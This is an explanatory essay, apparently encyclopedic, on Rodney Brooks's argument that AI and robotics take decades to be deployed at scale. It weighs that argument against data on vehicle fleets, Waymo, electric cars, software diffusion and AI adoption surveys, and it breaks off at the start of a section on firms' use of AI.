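# Rodney Brooks on the speed of deployment: why AI adoption lags predictions

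## What Brooks argued

In 2017, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that technology forecasters often wrongly assume a new system will be in wide use soon after someone has shown that it works. He called this error "speed of deployment". Brooks is an emeritus professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and ran its AI laboratory from 1997 to 2007, according to his biography on the MIT CSAIL website. He also co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and Robust.AI, which builds warehouse robots, so he has experience selling machines as well as designing them.

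Misjudging the speed of deployment is the last of seven errors that Brooks (2017) listed in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, which he posted on his blog on 7 September 2017. *MIT Technology Review* published a more tightly edited version, which the magazine's list of articles by Brooks dates to 6 October. He had just read a news story forecasting that robots would take half of today's jobs within 10 to 20 years, and that the number of American grounds and maintenance workers would fall from one million to 50,000. Brooks replied that no robots were then doing such work, and that there had been no realistic demonstrations of robots doing it.

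Brooks describes six other errors. People overestimate a technology's short-run effects and underestimate its long-run ones. They treat future technology as magic without limits, and they infer general competence from one good performance. They apply words such as "learn" to machines as if the words meant the same thing as they do for humans. They also assume that progress is exponential and imagine, as Hollywood does, a world in which only one thing has changed.

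### The argument step by step

Brooks makes his case mostly through examples and never lays it out formally. Put as premises, it runs like this:

1. Web companies can release new code almost hourly. The marginal cost of code, meaning the cost of supplying one more copy, is close to zero, and a company can withdraw a faulty version with little loss.
2. Hardware has a substantial marginal cost, and owners keep what they have paid for. The capital stock (all the equipment, vehicles and buildings in use at a given time) therefore has a long replacement cycle: decades can pass before the old items wear out or retire and new ones take their place.
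3. Factories resist reconfiguration even where computers already run them, because integration costs are high. These are the money, time and reorganisation it takes to make a new system work with existing systems, rules and people.
4. To have the effects that forecasters describe, AI must change what happens in supply chains, on factory floors and in other places where premises 2 and 3 hold.
5. Many AI researchers and pundits "imagine that the world is already digital", and so expect new AI systems to change such places almost at once.

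Brooks (2017) concludes that almost all innovations in robotics and AI take far longer to reach wide use than people inside or outside the field expect. His main example is self-driving cars, where he puts the delay at decades.

Brooks never states the fourth premise, though his argument depends heavily on it. An AI system that drafts letters reaches users through computers they already own, so it does not have to wait for factory machinery to be replaced. The conclusion is also a weaker reply to that week's news story than it seems, because a forecast of 10 to 20 years already allows for a decade or two of delay. His point about the two zeros was a stronger objection to the story.

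In the 2017 text, Brooks distinguishes code that a web company can change on its own servers from code on which a production line depends. His factory examples show how slowly the second kind can change. They include computers still running a version of Windows from 1990 and a maker of control equipment that aimed for three software upgrades every twenty years. The text therefore does not quite support summarizing his argument as "hardware is slow and software is fast".

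Brooks had already expressed this idea in a 1988 trade-magazine column, which he reprinted in his 2025 post *AI: great expectations*. Start-ups had recently promised that robots would revolutionise factories, and Brooks blamed their disappointment on programming problems, inflexible robots, the difficulty of integrating robots into manufacturing, and capital.

Later accounts tend to omit these reasons. When the technology writer Wladawsky-Berger (2025) picked out speed of deployment as one of four errors especially relevant to current excitement about AI, he quoted the lines about the world not being digital but left out the costs. Without the reasons, it is easy to attribute slow deployment to "inertia" instead. Wladawsky-Berger later quoted a Goldman Sachs article, which was not about Brooks, on the need for AI to overcome "corporate inertia". Brooks does not use the word in the 2017 essay,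 though a reader arguing against him does in a comment below it.

Brooks wrote about the cost of capital, the maxim "if it ain't broke, don't fix it", and the weeks consultants and tradespeople need to rewire a plant. A manager who leaves alone a computer that has done one job reliably for two decades may be acting on a calculation of cost rather than out of inertia. Cheaper robots would make capital less of an obstacle but would not speed up the rewiring. One of Brooks's remarks comes close to describing inertia in the ordinary sense: "You can not give away a good idea in this field."

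### Which predictions the error affects

Brooks sorts the predictions he criticises into four lettered groups. A is artificial general intelligence, by which he means autonomous agents that operate much like beings in the world. B is the singularity, the idea that an AI will become better than people at AI research and that progress will then take off by itself. C covers machines that are superhuman at getting things done and do not share human values. D covers machines that come to hate people and set out to destroy them. He labels the seventh error [B,C,D] in its heading.

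The letters mark where Brooks thinks an error does the most damage. He also says that all seven errors distort estimates of timing and likelihood for all four groups, so the problem applies to general AI even though A is missing here. He does not say why he left it out, but the reason is probably that someone could build a general AI in a laboratory without deploying it, whereas C and D are about machines acting on the world at large. Brooks himself applies the point to the stock example under C, an AI that seizes the world's resources to make paper clips. He calls it a fantasy because people will be worrying about physical wiring for decades to come. B fits the label less well. A program could improve its own code inside a data centre without anyone rewiring a factory, at least at first, and Brooks does not explain how slow deployment would restrain it.

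The seventh error bears mainly on rapid-impact claims, which are forecasts that AI will transform jobs, output or society within a few years of becoming capable. People often make these alongside short-timeline claims, which are forecasts that AI able to do most human intellectual work will exist within a few years. Brooks doubted short timelines too, but chiefly because he thought researchers had no real idea how to build such a system.

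### What counts as deployment

Deployment means putting a working technology into real use outside the laboratory, and deployment "at scale" means doing so in a large share of the places where people could use it. In arguments about speed, the word can refer to any of four events:

- First commercial use: a customer pays for a working product or service.
- Wide adoption: a large share of potential users have taken it up, adoption being the decision of a person or organisation to start using a technology.
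- Near-saturation: almost everyone who could use it does.
- Measurable economic effect: figures for output, productivity or employment move because of it.

Diffusion is the spread of adoption and depth of use through an economy over time. Even its start can be hard to identify. *Rodney Brooks on the Realities of Deploying Robots*, an article on his company's website, distinguishes between robots "produced", "shipped" and "deployed". A maker can announce that it has produced thousands of robots when very few have been deployed.

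Brooks argued that years can pass between a technology's first demonstration and its widespread use. On 1 January 2018 he published a long table of dated predictions, many of them marked NET, for "no earlier than". He predicted that electric cars would reach 30% of American car sales no earlier than 2027 and essentially all sales no earlier than 2038. Even then, gasoline cars bought in earlier years would still be on the road. For a robot that could get around almost any American home, he predicted a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035.

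A NET ("no earlier than") prediction fails only if the event happens before the stated year, so it still holds if the event comes thirty years later or never. A run of successful predictions is therefore good evidence that people who promised earlier dates were wrong, but it does little to show how long the delay will be. In mid-2026, for example, Brooks declared his 2027 date for electric cars safe because the electric share of American sales in 2025 had been below 8.5%, and added that the date was probably "wildly optimistic". He was right that the optimists' dates were too early, but by his own account his date was probably much too early as well.

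### From hardware to software

In his 2017 essay, Brooks treats web software as the exception to slow deployment, but four months later he had a case that did not fit: IPv6. This is a newer version of the addressing rules that let devices find one another on the internet. Engineers had defined it by 1996 because the old version, IPv4, was going to run out of addresses, yet 99% of traffic still used IPv4 in 2014. Brooks could find no technical obstacle. Based on his usual rules of thumb, such as how fast owners replace equipment and how badly they need the new thing, he would have expected universal use by about 2010.

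In the same set of predictions, Brooks made an exception for a conversational agent that could keep track of a long context without falling into repetitive patterns. He expected it to have a "fast track" from laboratory to wide deployment, with a demonstration no earlier than 2023 and deployed systems in 2025, because it could run on Google Home and Amazon Echo, voice-controlled speakers that people already had in their homes. So at the start of 2018, he still allowed that software could spread quickly where the machines to run it were in place.

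His estimates for robots varied in the following years. He told the magazine Luckbox (2019) that getting from a laboratory demonstration to a practical product takes 30 years. *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Robotics*, a 2024 post, gives a more detailed rule. A robot technology needs at least ten years beyond the demonstration to work 99.9% of the time, and every further ten years adds another nine, which would bring it to 99.99% after twenty years and 99.999% after thirty. These are rules of thumb from a long career rather than results derived from a body of data. They also cover only how long a machine takes to become reliable, not how long customers then take to buy it.

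Brooks blurs that distinction in the best-known restatement, his post *Deployment at scale takes decades* (2025). It describes a technique that lets a robot draw a map while working out where it is on that map. In 1985 Brooks and a pair of researchers in Toulouse independently had a central idea, that a robot can correct the errors that have built up in its record of the journey when it recognises a place it has been before. The method took about thirty years to start becoming practical. Brooks reports that hundreds of people spent some twenty of those years making it work properly, and that cheap graphics chips then made it usable at large scale. Most of the delay was research, so the example supports his case for steady public funding of science better than it supports the post's title.

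By then he was also saying that software in general is slow to be adopted. Interviewed for Newsweek's *The Myth Buster* in 2025, he returned to IPv6, noting that more than half of internet traffic still ran on the old version in 2024, and said that adoption takes a long time "even if it is software". He said software sits among so many other systems that nobody can just let it run without safeguards. He had given a related reason in a talk a year earlier, which Wladawsky-Berger summarised in *Artificial Intelligence*. Unless users carefully limit what an AI system does, Brooks said, they face a long tail of special cases that take decades to find and fix.

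Brooks (2026) makes the claim most fully in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, an essay from 1 August 2026. He argues that people go wrong by jumping between four processes that run at different speeds.

| Time scale | What it covers | Duration Brooks gives |
|---|---|---|
| Research | From new idea to solid laboratory demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes much longer |
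| Hype | From obscurity to daily coverage in the business press | None |
| Deployment at scale | From well-engineered product to mass adoption | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware |
| Reshaping the economy | Lasting change to how the economy works | More than 50 years of continuous deployment at scale |

The essay clears up much of the confusion in the 2025 post by separating research time from deployment time. It is less clear whether the periods should be added together. If the fifty years begin only once a technology is in mass use, software would take seventy years or more to go from finished product to changing the economy. If they begin with the first serious roll-out, the last two periods overlap and fifty years might be enough. Brooks says "essentially a human lifetime", which fits the longer reading better.

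The larger change since 2017 is in what Brooks says about software, which now "typically takes 20 years or more to scale up", with the operating system Linux as his example. In 2017 he treated web software as an exception that spread fast because another copy cost almost nothing. In 2026 he grants that another copy costs nothing but says that software spreads slowly anyway, because some firms wait to see how others fare and some people do not want to change how they work. He has therefore dropped the exception and much of his original explanation. The new reasons are much closer to inertia than those he gave about bombers or factory wiring.

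A reader commenting on the 2026 essay asked whether these cycles were getting shorter, perhaps taking ten years instead of twenty to fifty. Brooks answered that this was the mistake of thinking "this time is different", and that everyone in his examples had made it too. That is a fair warning about how people feel in the middle of a boom. But he picked the examples to illustrate slowness, so they cannot show how many other technologies spread faster.

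## Why equipment is replaced slowly

The US Air Force introduced the B-52H bomber, the oldest machine that Brooks described in 2017, in 1961 and still flies it. Brooks noted that the Air Force expected to keep the aircraft until at least 2040. It has since ordered new Rolls-Royce engines for its B-52s and now plans to fly the bombers into the 2050s.

The Minuteman III nuclear missile, which dates from 1970, also remains in service. Brooks wrote that its launch system relied on eight-inch floppy disks, but that detail is out of date. The Air Force replaced the disks with solid-state storage in June 2019, as the trade publication C4ISRNET reported that October. Owners can modernise one part of an old machine and keep the rest, so the machine's age doesn't reliably indicate the age of its parts.

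The old version of Windows that Brooks had seen in factories was Windows 3.0, which Microsoft stopped supporting in 2001. By 2017, those factories had been running it without support for sixteen years. Brooks doesn't say how many such computers there were, and the example shows only that a firm can keep one running that long.

Brooks's best example is the programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that switches factory motors and valves on and off. Manufacturers introduced PLCs in 1968 to replace relays, which are electromagnetic switches. Engineers still program many of them by drawing "ladder diagrams", which look like relay circuits. The international standard for PLC languages, IEC 61131-3, keeps these diagrams but also includes a text language closer to ordinary code, so Brooks somewhat overstated how little had changed.

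Unlike the bomber, PLCs are an old design that people still buy new. Brooks found them in brand-new factories, and on the day he wrote, Tesla was advertising for PLC technicians at its plant in Fremont, California. Equipment can therefore change slowly either because it lasts a long time or because buyers keep choosing the old kind.

### The replacement arithmetic

A simple formula separates these two causes. Suppose that the number of machines stays constant and that each lasts L years, so that owners replace 1/L of the stock every year. If a share s of each year's purchases is of the new kind, then after t years the new kind makes up this share of the stock:

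share = s × t / L (for t no greater than L)

Durable machines have a high L, and reluctant buyers keep s low.

For cars, L = 18. If every new car from today were driverless, half the fleet would be driverless after 9 years and all of it after 18. But buyers would switch gradually. If the driverless share of sales rose evenly from zero to 100% over ten years, those ten years would add as many driverless cars as five years of all-driverless sales, or 28% of the fleet. It would take four more years, 14 in total, for half the fleet to be driverless. The last conventional cars would leave the road after 28 years.

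Current American data support a vehicle life, L, of about 18 years. S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025) reports 289 million vehicles in use and just over 16 million new registrations in 2024, a ratio of about 18. It also reports that 4.5% of vehicles are scrapped each year, which implies a life of 22 years. The two estimates differ because the fleet is growing. Americans registered about 16 million new vehicles and scrapped about 13 million. If L is 22, the halfway points move from 9 and 14 years to 11 and 16.

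The formula also wrongly assumes that every car lasts equally long, when some crash early and others run for thirty years. If all cars lasted exactly 18 years, their average age would be 9. The real average was 12.8 in 2025 and reached 13 for the first time in 2026, according to Herald Economy's *“새차 너무 비싸”…차 한번 사면 13년씩 타는 미국인들* (2026). In the extreme case, where a new car is as likely to be scrapped as an old one, an overnight switch in sales would take 12.5 years to reach half the fleet instead of 9, and the actual time is somewhere between those two figures.

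American vehicles are also lasting longer. aftermarket MATTERS's *Low vehicle scrappage rates to fuel aftermarket growth* (2026) reports that scrappage between 2015 and 2025 was about one-fifth below the average for the previous 15 years, which kept some 22 million extra vehicles on the road. Brooks's expectation that many cars bought in 2017 would still be running in 2040 looks reasonable.

The delay varies between countries. Carscoops' *The Average Chinese Car Is Under 7 Years Old* (2026) reports that the average car in China is under 7 years old, compared with nearly 13 in the United States. This may be because Chinese owners scrap their cars sooner, or because many of them recently bought their first car. In either case, recent purchases make up more of the fleet, so a new kind of car can reach a large share of it sooner.

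### When owners scrap early

The arithmetic so far applies to owners who wait for their machines to wear out, but replacing a machine sooner can cost less. The Australian economist W. E. G. Salter gave a rule for when to do so in *Productivity and Technical Change* (1960). Under his rule, an owner should scrap a working machine once its running cost exceeds the running cost of a new one plus the new machine's purchase price spread over its life. The price of the old machine does not count, because the owner has already spent that money.

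For most private owners, cost favours keeping the vehicle they have. Barnard (2026), in *The US Vehicle Fleet Turns Over One Vehicle at a Time*, describes a reader who plans to keep repairing a 1995 Dodge Ram pickup inherited from his father. Repairs cost hundreds of dollars and occasionally thousands, while a new electric pickup costs $50,000. Spread over 18 years at 5% interest, that comes to about $4,300 a year. Replacing the old truck would save money only if it cost over $4,300 a year more to run than the new one.

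A driver's wage can reverse the result. Suppose a taxi company already owns an ordinary car and could buy a driverless one for $108,000, which it would pay off over five years at 5% interest. These are round figures chosen for illustration:

| Cost per year | Existing taxi with driver | New driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | $0 (already spent) | $25,000 |
| Energy, repairs, insurance | $15,000 | $15,000 |
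| Driver's wage | $50,000 | $0 |
| Remote helpers and depot staff | $0 | $10,000 |
| Total | $65,000 | $50,000 |

In the table, the company saves $15,000 a year by switching, even if its existing taxi is only a year old. That saving disappears if helpers and depot staff cost $25,000 per car instead of $10,000. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, likewise expects profitability to depend on how often people have to intervene. Someone who drives their own car pays no wage, so they would keep the old car at $15,000 a year rather than switch at $50,000.

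Driverless vehicles should spread through taxi and haulage fleets well before they become common among private owners. A taxi company would probably sell its old cars to private buyers instead of scrapping them, so a whole trade can change its equipment in a few years while the national fleet hardly changes.

Salter's comparison can also count against automation when a cheaper improvement is available. Replying to a reader of the 2017 essay, Brooks recalled a robot that iRobot built in the 1990s to clean shop floors. It combined sweeping, wet cleaning and polishing, which had needed three separate machines. Customers never adopted the automatic version, so iRobot licensed the design as a manually operated machine. That machine cut labour by two-thirds, which left much less in wages for a robot to save.

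### Building where nothing stood before

A new data centre can open before an old one is retired. The replacement formula assumed a constant number of machines, so a new one could enter only when an old one left. That limit does not apply when the stock is growing. If the owners of 100 machines add 100 of a new kind within a year, the new kind makes up half the stock by the end of that year, even if the old machines last 18 years and none are scrapped.

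Obtaining chips, equipment and electricity can also delay data centre construction. But these delays do not depend on how long older machines last, whereas the decades Brooks describes apply to replacing equipment already in use.

Brooks's argument also concerned different machines. A company can fill a new building with AI chips without changing the controls in a single factory.

### Self-driving cars since 1987

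Brooks's main example is the self-driving car, which goes back almost forty years. In 1987 Ernst Dickmanns and his team at the Bundeswehr University in Munich had a van drive itself for 20 kilometres along a public motorway at 90 kilometres an hour. In July 1995 a minivan from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States. Brooks describes that trip as made with no hands on the wheel and no feet on the pedals, but the computer controlled only the steering, for about 98% of the way. The two researchers on board, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem, worked the accelerator and brake.

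In Brooks's account, the idea of a practical driverless car caught on only after DARPA, the US defence research agency, held a race for such cars on mock city streets in 2007. He first rode in one of Google's experimental cars in 2012. Google's project became Waymo, now a separate company under Google's parent, Alphabet. In October 2020 Waymo began offering the general public taxi rides with no one at the wheel in the suburbs of Phoenix.

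The 33 years between the Munich motorway and that service went into making the technology work. The long life of cars explains none of the delay. In the formula, s was zero because there was no driverless car to buy. Brooks was right that deployment would take decades, but his point that today's cars will still be on the road in 2040 applies to a later stage, when most new cars are driverless and the old ones have not yet worn out.

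Waymo's fleet has since grown from 1,500 cars in May 2025 to 4,488 in November 2026, roughly doubling each year. By September 2026 it served 15 major cities in eight states and gave more than half a million paid rides a week with about 4,000 cars, according to Stumpf in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. That is about 18 rides per car per day, so robotaxis can carry a much larger share of trips than their share of cars on the road suggests. Passengers also don't have to scrap a car to use one.

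About one American vehicle in 64,000 is a Waymo, and if the company doubled its fleet every year, it would need more than nine years to reach 1%. Waymo is also behind its own targets. Technology Magazine's *Waymo Targets One Million Weekly Autonomous Trips by 2026* quotes co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana promising a million trips a week by the end of 2026. Waymo (2026) reported more than 400,000 rides a week in February and announced 500,000 in March. On 17 November a spokesperson still put the figure at "over half a million", according to the forecasting site FutureSearch. Ridership has probably grown in the meantime, since FutureSearch reports that weekly driverless mileage rose by about half between the second quarter and late November.

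Self-driving cars still have trouble on freeways, where Dickmanns began. Waymo stopped using freeways in May 2026 after several of its cars drove into sections closed for construction, and had started to return by late July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). Between 1 October and 9 November, its cars had eleven more incidents in closed lanes. California then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company stopped using freeways nationwide. The two recalls that followed each covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

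These recalls complicate Brooks's contrast between code and hardware. One concerned how the cars respond to police officers directing traffic, and Waymo had finished updating the cars' software before it filed the notice. No carmaker could have refitted thousands of vehicles by hand so cheaply. But every car runs the same software, so one fault can take the whole fleet off the freeways at once, and Waymo has no remedy yet for the fault involving closed freeway lanes. Federal investigators are also examining whether a late 2025 update failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, and most of the violations came after that update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

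### Electric cars

Electric cars are a better test of the replacement arithmetic, because anyone with enough money can already buy one. Brooks tracks their share of new American car sales by quarter. It rose from 5.3% at the start of 2022 to 8.9% in the third quarter of 2024, then fell to 7.4% by the second quarter of 2025. It jumped to 10.5% the next quarter as buyers hurried to claim federal tax credits before they ended on 30 September. The share for all of 2025 was still below 8.5%, far short of his 30%.

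In Norway, 89% of the new cars sold in 2024 were fully electric, which Brooks attributes largely to taxes on buying gasoline cars. If cars last 18 years in both countries, ten years of sales at Norway's rate would make 49% of the fleet electric, compared with less than 5% at a rate of 8.5%. Cars last equally long in both calculations, so the difference comes entirely from what people buy. Brooks himself calls electrification "a choice that a country makes", which is a large concession because it means a government willing to tax the alternative can speed up the deployment of hardware considerably.

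### How well Brooks's predictions have held up

Brooks has scored his 2018 predictions every January. In 2026 he judged that they had "held up pretty well" but were a little too optimistic overall. The industry's predictions did worse. Brooks keeps a list of twenty forecasts about self-driving cars that major executives had made by 2017, and by his reckoning none of the eighteen due by the end of 2025 had come true. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) gives the example of Elon Musk, who said in 2015 that a fully autonomous Tesla would appear in 2018 and have regulators' approval by 2021.

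Brooks grades his own predictions, and most of the dated ones are that something will happen "no earlier than" a given date, so a late arrival cannot refute them. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a post from mid-2026, he scored seven predictions before their dates had arrived and counted six as correct. One of the six was that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. He reasoned that Waymo would double from five cities to ten in 2026 and could not then grow fivefold in a single year.

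Brooks's starting figure was already too low. By FutureSearch's count, Waymo was in 11 cities in April, and it had reached 15 by September. The company reportedly wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, enough for 50 cities at its current average of about 270 cars per city. Brooks will probably still be right, though by a smaller margin than he thought, because Waymo would have to open in 35 more cities in little over a year and its cars are currently off the freeways.

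Waymo's cars still rely on people, so it is unclear whether they count as driverless. When a car cannot determine what to do, it can send a request to a remote worker, who might tell it to ignore a dead traffic light or turn the other way. Other workers go out to close doors left open by passengers. Brooks argues that this is not what companies promised in 2017, and a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 supports his argument. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that the staff fell behind, and stationary cars blocked intersections.

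Brooks applies his objection to remote helpers unevenly. He agreed to count services that use them towards the 50 cities, a prediction he expected to win anyway. He has not made the same allowance for his prediction that no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let passengers choose their own pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted. He still treats the prediction as open, partly because of the helpers and partly because the cars do not always stop where he asks. For a paying passenger with nobody in the driver's seat, the service is in real use, and the helpers are a cost of running it. By that standard his date was wrong because deployment came sooner than he expected.

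A few of Brooks's predictions also give a latest date, which makes them riskier and more informative. He expected tourist flights to the edge of space to run more than once a week by 2026, and now admits this was too optimistic. He also thinks his forecast that a major city would reserve a large area for driverless cars by 2031 is in "grave danger". Both cases suggest delays can be longer than he assumed.

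Brooks's biggest surprise was how quickly SpaceX increased launches of its Falcon 9 rocket. The company had launched it 46 times when he made his predictions, and 582 times by January 2026. He calls this growth of 38% a year "very high" for any complex technology and says he did not foresee it. He had made no prediction about Falcon 9 launches, so it does not count against him in his tables.

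## Whether software spreads faster

The long life of cars and factory equipment does little to slow the spread of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because people can open them in a web browser on phones and computers they already own. A company can supply a million new users without making anything for them to install, and it can switch all its customers to a better model at once. A firm that bought a chatbot in 2023 to tidy up its emails may have had a far more capable system by 2026 without deciding to buy anything else.

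Agents strengthen this objection to Brooks because they could lower the integration cost he stressed in 2017. An agent is a language model set up to carry out tasks with many steps. Connecting an old system to a new one is expensive because someone has to work out what the old one does and then write code to join the two. An agent can do both. It can also operate the old program through the screens and menus a clerk uses, so a firm that follows the rule "If it ain't broke, don't fix it" can keep its twenty-year-old accounts system and still adopt AI.

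Copying a language model is nearly free, but each answer it gives takes computing time, and AI companies often charge business customers by the token, which is a word or part of a word. In October 2026 Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, wrote that mainstream American companies were starting to see tokens as a cost that weighs on margins, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*. AI agents also can't do physical work such as pulling new cable through a factory. The objection that software spreads faster is strongest for office work, the subject of most forecasts about language models.

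### Linux and the firms that wait

Brooks argues that firms put off changing their practices even when copies of software cost nothing. He bases this on the history of Unix. Bell Labs began developing it in 1969, and commercial versions were on sale 15 years later, but Microsoft Windows became dominant. Linux, a free system modelled on Unix, followed in 1991. Brooks recalls that every computer science graduate student had heard of Linux within five years, yet Microsoft did not adopt it until 2012.

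Microsoft's adoption of Linux is an odd measure of how fast Linux spread, because Microsoft sold the main rival to it. By 2012 Linux already ran more than 90% of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. It was also the core of Android, Google's phone operating system, which had reached 400 million activated devices less than four years after the first one went on sale. But Linux still has only a small share of desktop computers after 35 years.

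Linux therefore took about four years to reach a mass market on phones and has not reached one on desktops. Phone buyers got Linux with a device they wanted anyway, and most never knew they had it. Desktop users had to remove Windows and find substitutes for programs they relied on. Asking a chatbot a question is much more like buying the phone, whereas handing an insurer's claims department over to AI agents is more like replacing Windows, because many people's work has to change at once.

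Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, now holds a view close to Brooks's. On a podcast in August 2026, he admitted that he had been wrong about a few things, including the economy, which "just has so much inertia". He said people keep buying from the same companies and want to use their tools in the same way, so "we've all been too ambitious on timelines". Wright (2026), in *Sam Altman Admits It’s Going to Take a Long Time*, calls this a camouflaged sales pitch, because Altman has long argued that gradual change will be easier to live with. The admission carries some weight because Altman has a commercial interest in fast adoption, but he was giving his impression and cited no figures.

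### Why the gains come late

Economic historians have a more exact explanation than inertia. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), Paul David asked why computers had done so little for measured productivity and looked for an answer in the history of electric motors. Edison's first central power stations opened in 1882, but electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and did not supply half until about 1920.

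A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long shafts near the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to the machines. At first, many owners replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then place machines in the order the work required, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others. Productivity in American manufacturing grew about five percentage points a year faster in the 1920s than in the decade before. David found that growth in electric motor capacity statistically accounted for about half of that acceleration.

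Part of the forty-year delay came from the durability of old factories, which David thought owners had good reason to keep while they were serviceable. An insurer can reorganise its claims department without replacing its building, so electrification probably overstates the delay for office software. But it shows that a firm can buy a new technology and get little from it until the work around it changes.

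In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson show how reorganizing work around a new technology distorts productivity statistics. Suppose a firm has 100 employees, and ten of them spend a year redesigning how the other 90 work. Official figures include the hours of all 100 but only the goods and services that the 90 produce, so measured productivity falls by 10%. The figures don't count the new procedures as an asset, so when those procedures later help the firm produce more, its productivity looks higher than it really is. On a graph, the dip and the later rise form a J.

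The three economists used the stock market values of American firms to estimate how much of this hidden investment had accompanied computer hardware and software. When they included it, the level of total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined) at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure. The J-curve also makes disappointing early results hard to interpret, because after four years a technology that will raise productivity after ten can look the same as one that never will.

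### The bottleneck

Even a very fast machine may do little for a process that consists mostly of other things. If AI speeds up a share p of the process by a factor k, and the remaining steps take as long as before, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. Suppose an insurance claim takes ten days, three for paperwork and seven for waiting on an inspector and the customer's replies. Here p is 0.3. If AI does the paperwork ten times as fast, the three days shrink to 0.3 and the claim takes 7.3 days, so the process is about 1.37 times as fast. Instant paperwork would raise that only to 1.43. If the insurer redesigned the process so that AI could handle 80% of it, the same tenfold gain would make the whole process 3.6 times as fast. Better models raise k, but raising p usually takes the kind of reorganisation that David described.

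The formula also applies to adoption, and so to the claim that agents will remove the work of integration. Suppose that software would normally take 20 years to spread and that writing and connecting code accounts for 30% of that time. Agents that do this work ten times as fast would cut the total to 14.6 years, or to 5.6 if code accounts for 80%. Brooks and his critics disagree largely about this share. His 2017 examples imply that it is modest in factories, where tradespeople have to rewire equipment. It could be much higher in a firm that works entirely on computers, though managers would still have to agree on who answers for the agent's mistakes.

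### Whether the delays are getting shorter

Brooks rejected a reader's suggestion that adoption cycles are getting shorter, but the best historical data at least partly support the reader. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but they adopted newer technologies faster than older ones.

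Those 45 years run from a technology's invention to its arrival in a country, when it may have only a few users. Comin and Martí Mestieri later measured arrival and subsequent use separately in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018). They found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon technologies arrived, but falling further behind in how much people used them. A quick arrival is therefore weak evidence that heavy use will soon follow. ChatGPT was available in most countries within months of its launch. That is among the fastest arrivals in history, but it doesn't establish how much use will follow.

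### How much people use AI

The fastest adoption figures come from surveys that ask whether people use AI at all. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) compared generative AI with the personal computer and the internet. They measured each from its first mass-market product, which was the IBM PC in 1981 for personal computers and ChatGPT in November 2022 for generative AI. By late 2024, about 45% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI. The PC had reached 20% three years after its launch, according to their summary for the St. Louis Fed.

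AI's lead over the PC was much smaller at work. The NBER's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI* reports that in an early wave of the survey, 28% of employed people used generative AI for their jobs after two years, compared with 25% for the PC at a similar stage. The researchers' working paper described workplace adoption as equally fast for both, and only the published version calls AI's faster. According to VentureBeat, they attributed AI's overall lead to use at home and thought the likely reason was that AI and PCs differed in cost and portability. A household in 1981 had to spend well over a thousand dollars on a PC, while ChatGPT was free to anyone who already had a computer or phone, so it benefited from four decades of hardware sales. The software objection predicts this faster spread, which could happen even if people change their habits no faster than before.

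The survey has continued. Use of any kind rose every quarter, from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026. Use at work slipped from 33.3% to 31.0% in late 2024, then rose every quarter to 45.2%. But these figures count a programmer who works with AI all day the same as someone who once asked it for a recipe. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that nearly 90% of users turn to these tools every week but only a quarter do so every day. That comes to about 15% of adults. The lab also notes that one of three surveys of use at work shows a decline.

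Gallup asks a random sample of American employees how often they use AI in their jobs. Its lowest category of user is those who do so "a few times a year". Daily use is far more common in technology companies (44%) and finance (29%) than in most other industries, where it ranges from 8% to 17%. For *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026 and asked the workers among them how much time AI saves. By the workers' own estimates, the 9% who save eight hours a week or more account for over half of all the hours saved.

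| Use in the United States, 2026 | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI for any purpose | 61.8% | Bick and colleagues, second quarter |
| Employed adults who use generative AI for their job | 45.2% | Bick and colleagues, second quarter |
| Employees who use AI at work a few times a year or more | 53% | Gallup, August |
| Employees who use AI at work a few times a week or more | 32% | Gallup, August |
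| Employees who use AI at work every day | 16% | Gallup, August |
| Workers who say AI saves them at least eight hours a week | 9% | Lazer and colleagues, summer |

A firm can use AI often without reorganising, much as some factory owners bought an electric motor but kept their drive shafts. In May 2026, 65% of employees whose organisations had introduced AI told Gallup that it had helped their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) found that frequent users mostly say they spend less time searching and writing, with no change in collaboration or mental effort.

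### How many firms use it

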